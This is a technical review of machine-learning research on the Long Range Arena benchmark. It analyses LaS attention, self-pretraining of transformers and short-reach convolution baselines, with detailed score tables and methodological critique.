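After setting the other two causes aside, Zimerman and Wolf conclude that existing transformers overfit the LRA, probably because they have the wrong inductive bias. As further evidence, they note that the models that do best on the benchmark contain layers with a strong inductive bias, and that LaS attention improves more with additional training data than other transformers do.

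Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy would help show whether the transformers overfit, but Zimerman and Wolf publish no training accuracies. The 2020 figures for Image give only mixed support for overfitting, and Path-X fits that explanation worse. Tay and colleagues write that no model learned anything on Path-X, whereas a model that overfits does learn its training data.

The observation about data also fits the argument poorly. More data is the most direct remedy for overfitting, so if ordinary transformers were overfitting, extra examples should help them a good deal. A small improvement suggests that something else is holding them back.

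To find out which inductive bias matters, Zimerman and Wolf compared the designs of twelve layers that do well on the LRA or other long-range benchmarks. All twelve have kernels that decay with distance, while features such as gating, complex numbers and special initialisation appear in only some of them. Several of the models also have smooth kernels, in which the weights at neighbouring distances are similar. From this comparison they drew their two principles, locality and smoothness.

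The survey included no unsuccessful models for comparison, so it can't show that decay causes success. Its threshold for LRA results was 85%, which narrowly excluded S4-FouT, a model that weights every position in its window equally and averaged 83.48% over five tasks. The twelve layers also decay in different ways. SGConv's decay is far gentler than the exponential form that Zimerman and Wolf chose for attention.

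### Distant dependencies from local steps

Zimerman and Wolf acknowledge that a preference for nearby positions seems odd for a long-range task. They argue that successful layers work hierarchically, building distant dependencies out of local ones, and that attention struggles to do this by comparing pairs of positions.

In Pathfinder, for example, one pixel's intensity gives a network almost no information about which path the pixel belongs to. The network has to join neighbouring pixels into dashes, and dashes into stretches of path, before it can usefully compare distant parts of the picture. A layer that favours nearby positions already gives neighbouring pixels more weight before training, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn which of the 1,024 positions are neighbours.

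Transformers can learn a bias towards nearby positions, as the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B show. The claim must therefore be that the bias is hard to learn from labels alone, which is closer to an optimisation explanation than Zimerman and Wolf allow.

They offer the hierarchy as an interpretation and don't test it. They don't look inside a trained S4 or LaS model for intermediate levels, or vary the amount of hierarchy in a task while keeping its length fixed. Other researchers later ran controlled tests on hierarchical data. A simpler reading of the same facts is that the tasks depend mainly on short stretches of the input, in which case a bias towards nearby positions would help whether or not the model builds any hierarchy. Miralles-González and colleagues find the decay common to these models counterintuitive for long-range modelling, and see it as a reason to question how well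 the benchmark represents long-range modelling.

### How LaS attention works

LaS attention changes the standard formula in two places:

LaS(Q, K, V) = AP[softmax(e^(−αD) ⊙ QKᵀ/√d)] V

D is the table of distances between positions. Multiplying each score by e^(−αD) shrinks it more at greater distances. AP stands for average pooling, which replaces each attention weight with the mean of the weights around it in the same row. The pooling covers three positions for Image and Pathfinder, and five for ListOps, Text and Retrieval. The models are causal.

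Each layer has eight heads with different decay rates. In the first head, α is 0, so there is no decay. The other rates are evenly spaced on an exponential scale and stay fixed during training. This lets each layer work at several scales, and Zimerman and Wolf expect the stack of layers to combine these scales to capture dependencies across the whole sequence.

The paper doesn't make clear how fast the scores shrink. It says that both α and e^(−α) lie between 0 and a constant B, but they can't both do so at the chosen B of 0.001 (0.0001 for Text). If α is at most 0.001, a score keeps at least 88% of its size at a distance of 127 positions and 37% at 1,000. If instead e^(−α) is at most 0.001, a score loses at least 99.9% of its size after one step, and the head can hardly distinguish between earlier positions. Only the first range allows α = 0, the value used in the first head.

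### Shrinking a score is not shrinking a weight

LaS attention applies decay to the score before the softmax, whereas a state space model's kernel applies it directly to the weight of a distant input. As the decay factor approaches 0, so does the score, but the softmax turns a score of 0 into e⁰ = 1 before it normalises the row. For the position's weight to approach 0, its score would have to fall towards minus infinity.

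ALiBi does push scores in that direction. The table compares the two methods' weights, before normalisation, at a distance where the LaS factor is 0.1. With the same rate, m = α, ALiBi subtracts 2.3 from the score at that distance.

| Original score | No bias | LaS: score × 0.1 | ALiBi: score − 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.1 | 1.35 | 2.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.005 |

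ALiBi divides every weight by ten. LaS decay reduces the weight of a good match, leaves the weight of a neutral match unchanged, and multiplies the weight of a bad match by about 15. A nearby key with a negative score can therefore end up with less weight than a distant key with the same original score.

If one neighbour has a score of 3 and 999 distant positions have scores close to 0, the neighbour gets 2% of the attention (20.1/(20.1 + 999)) and the distant positions share the other 98%. If ALiBi subtracted 10 from each distant score, the neighbour would get 99.8%.

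So with LaS decay, attention selects among nearby positions and averages distant ones together. This is a weaker locality than Zimerman and Wolf observed in convolution kernels, which ALiBi imitates more closely. Their pictures of attention in trained language models fit this account, since ordinary attention concentrated on nearby tokens while LaS attention reached further back, especially in the upper layers.

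### Smoothing is a local operation

The pooling step is simpler than it looks. Write A for the table of attention weights after the softmax, P for the table that carries out the averaging, and V for the values. Matrix multiplication gives the same result however one groups the factors, so

(AP)V = A(PV)

The left side smooths the attention weights and then applies them to the values. The right side averages each value with its neighbours and then applies ordinary attention. Suppose a head puts all its weight on position 10 and the pooling covers three positions. Smoothing spreads the weight over positions 9, 10 and 11, so the output is (v₉ + v₁₀ + v₁₁)/3. Averaging the values first and then selecting position 10 produces the same vector.

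Smoothing is therefore a short convolution over the values, with three or five equal weights. Zimerman and Wolf present smoothness and locality as separate principles, but smoothing in LaS attention also combines neighbours, arguably more literally than the locality mechanism does. MEGA instead averages the inputs to the queries and keys, but not the values.

An ordinary transformer could learn such an average only by making some heads attend to nearby positions. LaS attention includes the average in every layer from the start, so six layers of width five can carry information 12 positions in each direction by averaging alone, though a causal mask may block the forward half.

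### Scores on the LRA

Zimerman and Wolf built their models on the published code for S4. They kept most of its settings but made some cuts to model width and training time to reduce computation. Each run took at most two days on one graphics processor, and each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
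| Transformer, 2020 | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Transformer, retrained | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 | 42.94 | 71.83 | 59.24 |
| Luna | 37.98 | 65.78 | 79.56 | 47.86 | 78.55 | 61.95 |
| LaS, blocks of 128 | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 54.61 | 65.73 |
| LaS | 53.05 | 79.28 | 85.56 | 70.44 | 81.62 | 73.99 |
| S4, first version | 58.35 | 76.02 | 87.09 | 87.26 | 86.05 | 78.95 |
| S4, updated | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 84.03 |

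LaS attention beat every earlier transformer variant in the comparison on all five tasks. Its average score is 19.60 points higher than the 2020 transformer's and 14.75 points higher than the retrained transformer's. The 14.75-point gain closes about 60% of the gap between the retrained transformer and the updated S4. The largest improvement is on Image, where information about adjacent pixels should help most.

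Zimerman and Wolf report no result for Path-X, so their average for LaS covers five tasks, while the S4 average of 86.09 in the same table covers six. LaS trails S4 by 12 points when these averages are compared, but by 10 points over the same five tasks.

They suggest that part of this gap arises because the updated S4 is bidirectional and their models are not. LaS scored 5 points below the first version of S4, which was also causal. On Text, where both models had four layers with 64 features, LaS scored 3 points higher.

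The gain over the transformer is harder to interpret, because Zimerman and Wolf took the transformer scores from earlier papers and don't report results for an ordinary transformer trained with their own code and settings. Their depth, normalisation and learning rates follow S4's. Their mean pooling before the classifier presumably does too, whereas Tay and colleagues classified reviews from a single special token. Any of these differences could account for some of the 14.75 points. Model size can't explain the gain on Text, since the LaS model for that task was much smaller than the transformers it beat.

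They also tested LaS on handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time. LaS scored 99.18% and a transformer scored 98.90%. When the pixels were in a fixed scrambled order, so that pixels next to each other in the sequence were no longer related by position in the picture, LaS scored 98.05% and the transformer 97.90%. A locality bias should not help with scrambled digits, but the differences are tiny and the transformer scores again come from another paper.

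### Decay, smoothing and ALiBi compared

Zimerman and Wolf made a better-controlled comparison by training their own models with one or both operations. To reduce computation, they confined attention to separate blocks of 128 positions. They left out Pathfinder because the model with blocks did so badly on it.

| Added to attention in blocks | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Four-task average |
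|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 39.94 | 66.10 | 77.61 | 42.24 | 56.47 |
| Decay | 41.08 | 70.65 | 81.42 | 59.48 | 63.16 |
| Smoothing | 46.13 | 75.86 | 80.64 | 61.38 | 66.00 |
| Smoothing and ALiBi | 40.61 | 66.35 | 81.02 | 51.68 | 59.92 |
| Smoothing and decay | 46.21 | 79.11 | 83.84 | 64.90 | 68.52 |

Smoothing contributes more than decay. Adding it to a model that already has decay raises the average by 5.36 points, while adding decay to a model with smoothing raises it by 2.52. On ListOps, decay adds only 0.08 points to smoothing. (The paper's text attributes these two sets of differences to the wrong components, which makes decay look like the more important one.)

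The table has no row for attention in blocks without either operation, so it doesn't show how much each one improves on a plain model. The retrained transformer from 2021 averages 56.10 on these four tasks, almost the same as the model with ALiBi, but it used full attention and different settings.

ALiBi is the only method here that reliably gives distant positions less weight, and it did worst. Adding it to smoothing lowered the average by 6.08 points, with losses of nearly 10 points on both Text and Image. These results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the locality explanation, because ALiBi should have helped if transformers merely needed to put more weight on nearby positions.

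ALiBi may have done poorly for several reasons. Press and colleagues designed it for a different purpose, and Zimerman and Wolf don't mention tuning its slopes for the LRA. Their formula also divides ALiBi's penalty by √d, along with the attention scores. If their code does the same, the penalty in a model with 256 features and eight heads is about 5.7 times weaker than in the original. Attention within blocks of 128 positions is already fairly local, so ALiBi may have had little to add, though that wouldn't explain why it made results worse.

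Decay's better score is also puzzling. If α is at most 0.001, decay reduces attention scores within a block by no more than 12%, and it is hard to see how so small a change could raise accuracy on Image 17 points above ALiBi's. Either the code used larger values of α, or much of the difference arose because ALiBi hurt performance.

Smoothing gave the clearest positive result. A fixed average over three or five neighbouring values, with no learned parameters, did better than either way of building distance into the attention scores. This supports the idea that these models benefit from combining adjacent elements early on, but gives much less support to the idea that attention should fade with distance.

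### Shorter context and more data

A model with a locality bias might do well by ignoring distant positions. To test this, Zimerman and Wolf restricted attention in LaS models to smaller and smaller blocks on Image, Text, ListOps and Pathfinder. Accuracy fell significantly on all four as the blocks shrank, and they conclude that LaS attention makes good use of a long context.

The size of the loss depends on the task. Going from full attention to blocks of 128 hardly affected Text but lowered the score by 1.72 points on Retrieval, 5.54 on Image, 6.84 on ListOps and 27.01 on Pathfinder. Any large loss on Text must therefore come from blocks of fewer than 128 letters, or about twenty words, which is a short context for a review of up to 4,000 letters.

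Separate blocks also remove some local information. In a 32 × 32 picture, a block of 128 pixels holds four rows, so no layer can connect the part of a path in the fourth row to the part in the fifth. Smoothing the weights within a block doesn't restore this connection. Accuracy on Pathfinder falls almost to chance, which shows that information has to cross these boundaries, but a sliding window would have been a better test of how far it has to travel.

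They also trained LaS models on varying numbers of examples from the same four tasks, and accuracy rose steadily with more data. This is consistent with a generalisation problem that LaS attention has only partly solved. The evidence would be stronger if training accuracy had already been close to 100% with the smaller training sets.

### Additions in the 2024 version

The conference version, *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (Zimerman and Wolf, 2024), keeps the LRA scores, the theorem and the comparison of components, including the misassigned differences. It adds tests on tasks where locality and smoothness should not help.

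In one of these, called Select, the model must pick an element from a sequence. With identical settings, ordinary attention scored 0.971 and LaS attention 0.783, where 1 is perfect. LaS scored lower because its formula pools attention over three positions. No position can then hold more than a third of a head's weight, so the head can't copy one value without mixing in its neighbours. On two tasks that ask for a running total and a running maximum, LaS scored 0.997 and 0.995, while ordinary attention scored 1.0 on both.

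Language modelling gave mixed results. On Text8 and Enwik8, two collections of Wikipedia text, six-layer LaS models used slightly fewer bits per byte than ordinary transformers (1.3332 against 1.3557, and 1.2826 against 1.2885). On the larger WikiText-103, with twelve layers, LaS attention raised perplexity from 20.20 to 21.87. Decay alone gave 20.34 and smoothing alone 21.69, so smoothing, the operation that had helped most on the LRA, caused nearly all of the increase. Zimerman and Wolf think the bias is useful mainly when data are scarce. Alternatively, averaging neighbours may work better for letters than for words, since researchers usually model the two smaller collections character by character.

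The new version also cites *Never Train from Scratch*, in which Amos, Berant and Gupta narrowed the gap by pretraining ordinary transformers on the tasks' own data. Zimerman and Wolf count this as support for their proposal because, they argue, pretraining strengthens a model's inductive bias. But pretraining changes only the initial weights for training on the labels, not the architecture, so the improvement could just as well come from easier optimisation.

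## 2023 to 2024: Pretraining on the task's own data closes the gap

Unlike Zimerman and Wolf, Amos and colleagues kept the transformer's design and changed how it was trained. Before showing each model any labels, they trained it to predict hidden or upcoming elements of the task's own inputs, a procedure called self-pretraining. Transformers trained this way scored about as well as S4 on the LRA. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

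### How self-pretraining works

In the first stage, the model receives the training inputs without their labels. The masked version hides a fixed share of the elements, and the model predicts them from what remains on both sides. Training minimises the average error over the set M of hidden positions:

loss = (1/|M|) Σ ℓ(x̂ₜ, xₜ), summed over all t in M

Here xₜ is the original element at position t, x̂ₜ is the model's prediction, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. In the causal version, the model predicts each element from the earlier ones, as most language models do, and no input elements are hidden.

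In the first stage, Amos and colleagues hid 50% of the pixels in the three picture tasks, 15% of the characters in Text and Retrieval, and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. In the second stage, a classifier replaces the layer that predicted single elements, and training on the labels updates all the weights. An Image example with half its pixels hidden gives the model 512 values to predict in the first stage, but only one label in the second.

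This pretraining uses only the task's training set, unlike the pretraining of BigBird or Linformer. Coser and colleagues trace the idea to 2021 work on images, and cite later studies in speaker verification, medical imaging and language. In the language study, pretraining on a task's own texts could match pretraining on a huge external collection.

### Scores at the 2020 model sizes

Amos and colleagues began with models of about the same size as those of Tay and colleagues.

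| Transformer | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 2020 | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | chance | 53.66 (Path-X as 50) |
| Masked self-pretraining | 59.75 | 89.27 | 88.64 | 74.22 | 88.45 | 87.73 | 81.34 |
| Causal self-pretraining | 59.15 | 88.81 | 90.38 | 76.00 | 88.49 | 88.05 | 81.81 |

Causal pretraining did as well as masked pretraining even on images, where there is no obvious benefit in seeing only the earlier pixels. The most surprising gain was on ListOps, where accuracy rose by 23 points even though the digits are random and the context rarely reveals a hidden one. The model can perhaps still learn the format of the expressions, for example that an operation follows every opening bracket.

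The increase from 53.66 to 81.81 overstates the effect of pretraining, because the lower figure comes from the 2020 paper. Amos and colleagues used newer code and classified sequences from an average, a maximum or the last vector instead of one special token. Coser and colleagues later used that code on the five shorter tasks, where their transformers averaged 60.0% from scratch and 78.0% after masked self-pretraining, using each run's best held-out accuracy.

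Other reruns from scratch also scored near 60. *Luna* (2021) reports 59.24, and *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a faster way of computing attention, reports 59.3. At these sizes, then, self-pretraining adds about 18 points to the five-task average, rather than the 26 suggested by comparison with the 2020 scores.

### Path-X

No transformer in the 2020 comparison beat chance on Path-X. *FlashAttention* reported the first transformer to do so, with an accuracy of 61.4%. Standard attention writes its table of scores to the graphics processor's main memory. The paper's method computes the same result in small blocks inside the processor's faster on-chip memory and never stores the whole table, so its memory use grows in proportion to the sequence length rather than its square.

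The training method also helped. The developers first trained the model on 64 × 64 drawings, then copied its position vectors onto the finer grid so that the new model started with some information about which pixels lay close together in the picture. They then trained it on Path-X for two rounds of 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The second round added about four points, after which the model began to overfit. A sparse version of the model, which skips most blocks of the table, reached 56.0% on Path-X and 63.1% on a version of the task with 65,536 pixels. The developers note that the larger drawings have relatively shorter paths, which makes that task easier.

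Amos and colleagues reached 88.05% without the smaller drawings, using four layers and vectors of 128 numbers. To save computation on Path-X, they split the 16,384 positions into four blocks of 4,096 and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. A block covers 32 of the picture's 128 rows, so in the masked model a pixel in a middle block can attend to three quarters of the picture in one layer. Three layers are enough to connect the first block with the last. A window this wide excludes some distant pixels but does very little to favour near ones.

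Training the same small model from scratch failed with every pooling method tried. The paper also reports that a transformer trained from scratch reached no more than 52% accuracy on the training drawings after two days on four graphics processors. With one day of pretraining and one day of training on the labels, training accuracy reached at least 78%. Training from scratch therefore failed because of poor optimisation, not overfitting.

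But pretraining wasn't essential. A slightly larger transformer with rotary encoding scored 84.72% on Path-X when trained from scratch, presumably with a longer run. The corresponding model scored 76.64% on Pathfinder, the small version of the task. Amos and colleagues don't explain why the Path-X score was higher, and the result is hard to reconcile with the 2020 view that sequence length made Path-X so difficult.

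### Larger models and rotary encoding

For the comparison with S4, Amos and colleagues enlarged most of the transformers and replaced the added position vectors with rotary encoding.

| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.90 | 61.49 | 59.60 | 61.25 |
| Text | 79.08 | 91.02 | 86.82 | 90.34 |
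| Retrieval | 82.31 | 91.57 | 90.90 | 88.74 |
| Image | 75.04 | 86.04 | 88.65 | 89.36 |
| Pathfinder | 76.64 | 94.16 | 94.20 | 94.92 |
| Path-X | 84.72 | 92.98 | 96.35 | 96.94 |
| Six-task average | 74.28 | 86.21 | 86.09 | 86.93 |

(The published average for self-pretrained S4 is 86.75, but its six scores average 86.93.)

The often-quoted comparison of 86.21 with 86.09 is between a pretrained transformer and an S4 trained from scratch. When both models are trained the same way, S4 leads by 11.8 points from scratch and by 0.7 after self-pretraining. The transformer scores higher on the three symbol tasks, and S4 on the three pixel tasks. MEGA, which uses a moving average inside attention, scores higher than either, reaching 88.21 without pretraining.

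How much of the improvement came from pretraining depends on the order in which one makes the changes:

| Transformer (six-task average) | From scratch | Masked self-pretraining | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 design | 53.66 | 81.34 | 27.68 |
| Larger, with rotary encoding | 74.28 | 86.21 | 11.93 |
| Gain from the new design | 20.62 | 4.87 | |

The new design adds about 21 points without pretraining but only 5 with it, so the benefits of the two changes evidently overlap a great deal. Part of the 21 points also comes from the weak training of 2020, as explained above.

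The effects of size and rotary encoding are harder to separate from each other. The ListOps and Text models were the same size in both designs, with six layers and 512 features. Trained from scratch, they scored 40.2% on ListOps and 65.3% on Text without rotary encoding (Coser and colleagues), and 47.90% and 79.08% with it (Amos and colleagues). The encoding appears to add about 8 points on ListOps and 14 on Text.

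Coser and colleagues tested the effect of the encoding directly and got a different result. They swapped the encodings in the small Image and Pathfinder models and trained them from scratch. Rotary encoding scored 48.7% on Image and 67.9% on Pathfinder, compared with 50.1% and 67.1% for the added sines and cosines. Amos and colleagues, however, report 68.51% on Image for a rotary transformer with 100,000 parameters, about the size of the 2020 model. The two groups' Image results differ by about 20 points, even though they used the same encoding, the same pictures and transformers of similar size. After self-pretraining, their results are almost identical (74.1% and 74.43%).

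The two groups' baselines probably differ because of training settings, though neither group identifies which ones. Self-pretraining improves a small Image model by 25 points over one group's baseline but by only 6 over the other's. In 2025, Miralles-González and colleagues obtained competitive transformer scores with data augmentation and no separate pretraining stage.

Size alone does not close the gap on Image, as the accuracies by number of parameters show:

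| Model | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 68.51 | 68.51 | 71.50 | 75.04 | 77.88 |
| Transformer, self-pretrained | 74.43 | 76.36 | 84.83 | 86.04 | 86.54 |
| S4, from scratch | 81.36 | 83.63 | 84.81 | 88.65 | 85.73 |
| S4, self-pretrained | 83.45 | 86.39 | 88.67 | 89.36 | 88.72 |

When both are trained from scratch, the smallest S4 beats the largest transformer. After self-pretraining, S4 still leads by 9 or 10 points at the two smallest sizes, but by only 2 to 4 points at a million parameters or more. Pretraining on 45,000 pictures apparently isn't enough to offset the advantage of S4's design for a small transformer, though it nearly is for a larger one.

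### Compute and data

Self-pretraining tripled total training time for Coser and colleagues, who pretrained for 200 epochs before training on the labels for 100. To check that the gain didn't come only from longer training, Amos and colleagues fixed the total at 150 epochs for Image and 30 for Text, and varied the share used for pretraining.

| Share of epochs spent on pretraining | Transformer, Image | Transformer, Text | S4, Image | S4, Text |
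|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.04 | 79.08 | 87.83 | 87.51 |
| 20% | 84.45 | 90.20 | 87.15 | 89.50 |
| 40% | 84.95 | 90.56 | 87.72 | 89.10 |
| 60% | 84.32 | 90.65 | 87.63 | 88.87 |

Thirty epochs of pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on Image by more than 9 points, even though they left fewer epochs for training on the labels. Epochs are a fair unit of comparison because Coser and colleagues found that a pretraining epoch takes nearly as long as an epoch of training on the labels. However, the test covers only two tasks, and its result may not hold for Pathfinder. In the replication, ten epochs of pretraining were enough for most of the gain on Image and ListOps, while Pathfinder needed close to the full 200.

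Amos and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for Image and Text, though only with S4. The smallest sets held 0.5% of the examples, or about 225 pictures and 125 reviews. Self-pretraining improved accuracy only modestly with all the data, but by as much as 30% in relative terms when data were scarce. S4's built-in preferences therefore don't fully replace learning from the inputs.

### A language model on the same tasks

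Amos and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on a large text collection would help more than pretraining on a few tens of thousands of examples. They compared Pythia 70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters pretrained on such a collection, with a randomly initialised copy. Both had to read single characters and pixels instead of the word pieces that Pythia normally receives.

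| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Five-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, random start | 41.20 | 69.29 | 76.45 | 52.55 | 74.31 | 62.76 |
| Pythia 70M, pretrained on text | 43.05 | 83.41 | 84.29 | 67.41 | 80.05 | 71.64 |
| Rotary transformer, from scratch | 47.90 | 79.08 | 82.31 | 75.04 | 76.64 | 72.19 |
| Rotary transformer, self-pretrained | 61.49 | 91.02 | 91.57 | 86.04 | 94.16 | 84.86 |

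Pretraining raises Pythia's average by nearly 9 points over five tasks, but the published averages differ by only about 5 because they cover different sets of tasks. The pretrained model's 68.04 includes a sixth task, Path-X, counted as 50 because running Pythia on it would have taken too much computation, while the randomly initialized model's 62.76 leaves Path-X out. Over the five tasks, pretrained Pythia is also almost level with the rotary transformer trained from scratch, though the mismatch makes it seem well behind.

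Pretraining on text raised accuracy on Image by 15 points, even though a language model's training data presumably contains few rows of pixels. Some of what a model learns in pretraining must therefore be quite general. Much of it is still specific to the data, since a much smaller model scored 13 points higher than Pythia after self-pretraining. Text pretraining helped least on ListOps, where it added under 2 points.

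### Simple recurrences and learned kernels

Amos and colleagues then asked whether S4 still needs its elaborate design if it can learn from the inputs first. They compared it with a diagonal linear recurrence, in which Λ is a diagonal matrix and 1 is a column of ones:

xₙ = Λxₙ₋₁ + 1uₙ
yₙ = Cxₙ

This model omits S4's continuous-time system, step sizes and rank-one correction, as well as the input scaling that Orvieto and colleagues needed on Path-X. Each model started from either values designed for long memory or random ones. The averages cover ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X.

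| Model and starting values | From scratch | After self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| S4, designed | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| S4, random | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| Diagonal recurrence, designed | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Diagonal recurrence, random | 55.0 | 80.5 |

(These are the published averages. Three of them differ by up to 0.2 points from the mean of the task scores.)

Self-pretraining narrows the range of average scores across models from 28 points to 4. On Path-X, it raised the accuracy of a diagonal recurrence started from random values from 50.04% to 94.59%, so a model can learn from unlabelled images the long-memory starting point that S4's developers thought so important.

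When trained from scratch with random starting values, S4 scored slightly higher on Text than with its usual ones (88.34%, against 86.82%) but fell from 88.65% to 75.56% on Image, about the same as the rotary transformer trained from scratch. S4's lead over that transformer thus seems to come almost entirely from its starting values on Image, and from something else in its design on Text.

Amos and colleagues examined S4's kernels after pretraining and before any training on labels. For each distance, they took the largest absolute kernel weight over all features, which limits how strongly an input that far away can affect the layer's output. The standard starting kernels decay at a fixed rate, while the learned kernels' decay rates varied by task and layer. On Text, the learned kernels were more local than the standard ones, and the pretrained model was also more accurate (90.34%, against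 86.82%).

On Path-X, S4's learned kernels had peaks at multiples of 128, the distance in the sequence between vertically adjacent pixels. The kernels therefore linked pixels that were far apart in the sequence but close together in the image, which a kernel that simply fades with distance cannot do. This result favours a version of the locality explanation in which nearness refers to the structure of the data rather than position in the sequence. The pretraining objective would be expected to produce this pattern, since the best clues to a hidden pixel or letter are usually next to it. The pattern does not show whether the labels depend on the same neighbours.

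Self-pretraining also raised S4's accuracy on the 65,536-pixel version of Path-X from 67.82% to 87.11%. Amos and colleagues could not run their transformers at that sequence length.

### Speech, where a gap remains

Outside the LRA, the gap did not always close. On colour CIFAR-10 images, read one pixel at a time, self-pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 79.41% to 90.29%, close to S4's 91.67%. But on Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken words, the bidirectional transformer improved only from 86.93% to 91.49%, while S4 reached 96.52%. For the causal models, the gap was about 9 points with or without pretraining. The transformers again attended only within each block and its neighbours, which may have lowered their accuracy. On raw audio, S4's built-in biases may also help more than what a transformer can learn from the training clips.

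### Whether it is still the same test

Since Tay and colleagues excluded pretraining in order to compare designs, the new transformer scores answer a question that the benchmark deliberately left out.

Self-pretraining addresses some of the original concerns. Every model learns from the same examples, so none gains an advantage from a better text collection. Self-pretraining also takes fairly little compute. Except on the longest tasks, each stage took at most a day on one GPU. Path-X took up to five days on four GPUs.

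The objection is stronger when inductive bias itself is the subject. Training from scratch is the right test of which designs favour useful patterns before seeing data, because pretraining partly erases the differences being measured. Self-pretraining raises S4's score by less than a point and the transformer's by 12, which is evidence that S4 starts with something the transformer has to learn. Amos and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue that scores from scratch exaggerate how much architectures differ in ordinary use, which nearly always includes pretraining. Scores from the two procedures should not be ranked together unless every model has been through both.

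### What pretraining might supply

The results show that attention can handle these tasks. Zimerman and Wolf's theorem had shown only that a very wide attention layer could imitate a state space model. Here, ordinary transformers of the sizes used in 2020 reached 88% on Path-X and 89% on Text, so training can find suitable weights even in small models. A high score therefore doesn't require a built-in preference for nearby positions.

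Transformers might still need to learn a preference for nearby positions. Training a model to predict a hidden letter or pixel strongly favours using the neighbouring ones, so pretraining could teach the bias that Zimerman and Wolf wanted to build in. Amos and colleagues examined the internals of S4 but not of their transformers, and their experiments can't distinguish this effect from other benefits of pretraining, such as better-scaled weights or useful features of the data.

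They attribute the gain mainly to generalisation because most of their models trained from scratch had almost perfect training accuracy. Their Path-X run doesn't fit that explanation. Coser and colleagues later examined what self-pretraining changes inside attention and concluded that the main difficulty was optimisation.

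## 2025: How much distant information the tasks need

Self-pretrained transformers matched S4, but this did not show whether the tasks need distant information. In January 2025, Miralles-González and colleagues tested this by training networks that cannot relate elements beyond a fixed distance. On Text and Retrieval, a network that can only relate letters up to 16 positions apart scored within 1.5 points of MEGA, which combines attention with moving averages and led the benchmark at the time.

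### Networks with a short reach

The test networks are plain stacks of convolutions. Each layer applies a kernel centred on the current position, then a nonlinear function and a linear layer. A kernel of K positions reaches (K − 1)/2 positions to each side in one layer. The networks for Text and Retrieval have four layers, and the others have six. With a kernel of 5, a four-layer network therefore reaches 2 × 4 = 8 bytes to each side.

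| Kernel | Reach, four layers | Text | Retrieval | Reach, six layers | Image | Pathfinder | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 12 | 46.63 | 51.80 | 45.24 |
| 7 | 12 | 90.61 | 90.48 | 18 | 49.05 | 51.42 | 49.26 |
| 11 | 20 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 30 | 64.47 | 51.56 | 50.59 |
| 21 | 40 | 90.26 | 89.71 | 60 | 70.25 | 52.01 | 52.28 |
| 31 | 60 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 90 | 79.84 | 51.20 | 52.93 |
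| 61 | 120 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 180 | 83.62 | 72.28 | 52.73 |
| MEGA | everything | 90.43 | 91.25 | everything | 90.44 | 96.01 | 63.14 |

Only the final mean pooling combines information from distant parts of the input, and it gives the classifier an average of local features without their positions.

On Text, with a kernel of 5, each final vector draws on 17 bytes of input, enough for a phrase like "a complete waste". Adding up the evidence from such phrases is enough to reach 88.96% accuracy, close to the high 80s that Tay and colleagues cite for models that receive whole words.

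Retrieval works much the same way. The average for each paper is roughly a tally of its words and short phrases, and papers that cite each other tend to share vocabulary.

Wider kernels lowered the Text score. A kernel of 61 can represent anything that a kernel of 7 can, by setting the outer weights to zero, so the five-point drop must come from training, probably from overfitting. The convolution in each layer has about 164,000 weights with a kernel of 5 and 2 million with a kernel of 61, and the task has only 25,000 training reviews. Because widening the kernel also enlarges the network, some of the improvement on Image may come from the network's size.

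The Text result also helps explain why transformers with sliding windows scored only 65.7% on this task in 2021. Their windows held far more than 17 bytes, so the models had the necessary information but failed to use it. A convolution has a separate weight for each distance, so it can distinguish "not" from "ton" from the start. Attention must extract the order of the letters from its positional encoding.

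### Pictures in rows of 32 pixels

With a kernel of 5, the receptive field on the Image task is 25 pixels wide, less than one row, so the network cannot relate a pixel to the one below it before the final average. It still scored 46.63%, four points more than the 2020 transformer, which could compare any two pixels.

Accuracy on Image rises to 83.62% with a kernel of 61, seven points below MEGA. At that size, the receptive field covers 361 positions, or about 11 of the image's 32 rows. This is local by the standards of image recognition, but much less extreme than the result on Text.

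On Pathfinder, the networks stayed at chance up to a kernel of 31 and then jumped to 72.28%. The width of a row may explain the jump. One layer can compare two pixels only if a single output draws on both, so with a kernel of size K they can be at most K − 1 positions apart. A kernel of 31 allows a distance of 30, one short of the nearest pixel in the row below. A kernel of 61 allows a distance of 60, so one layer can detect that a dash continues in the next row.

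This can't be the whole explanation, because two layers with kernels of 31 can also connect neighbouring rows, and such a network reached almost 80% on Image. But in Pathfinder the network has to follow a path through many rows, and six layers with kernels of 31 reach less than three rows up or down. If the row width is what matters, a kernel of 35 should already do better than chance. Miralles-González and colleagues tested no kernel sizes between 31 and 61, or above 61.

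The Pathfinder networks also used a weaker convolution, which divides the features into 32 groups and combines only features within the same group. The networks for the other tasks combine all the features. The weaker convolution may account for part of the low score.

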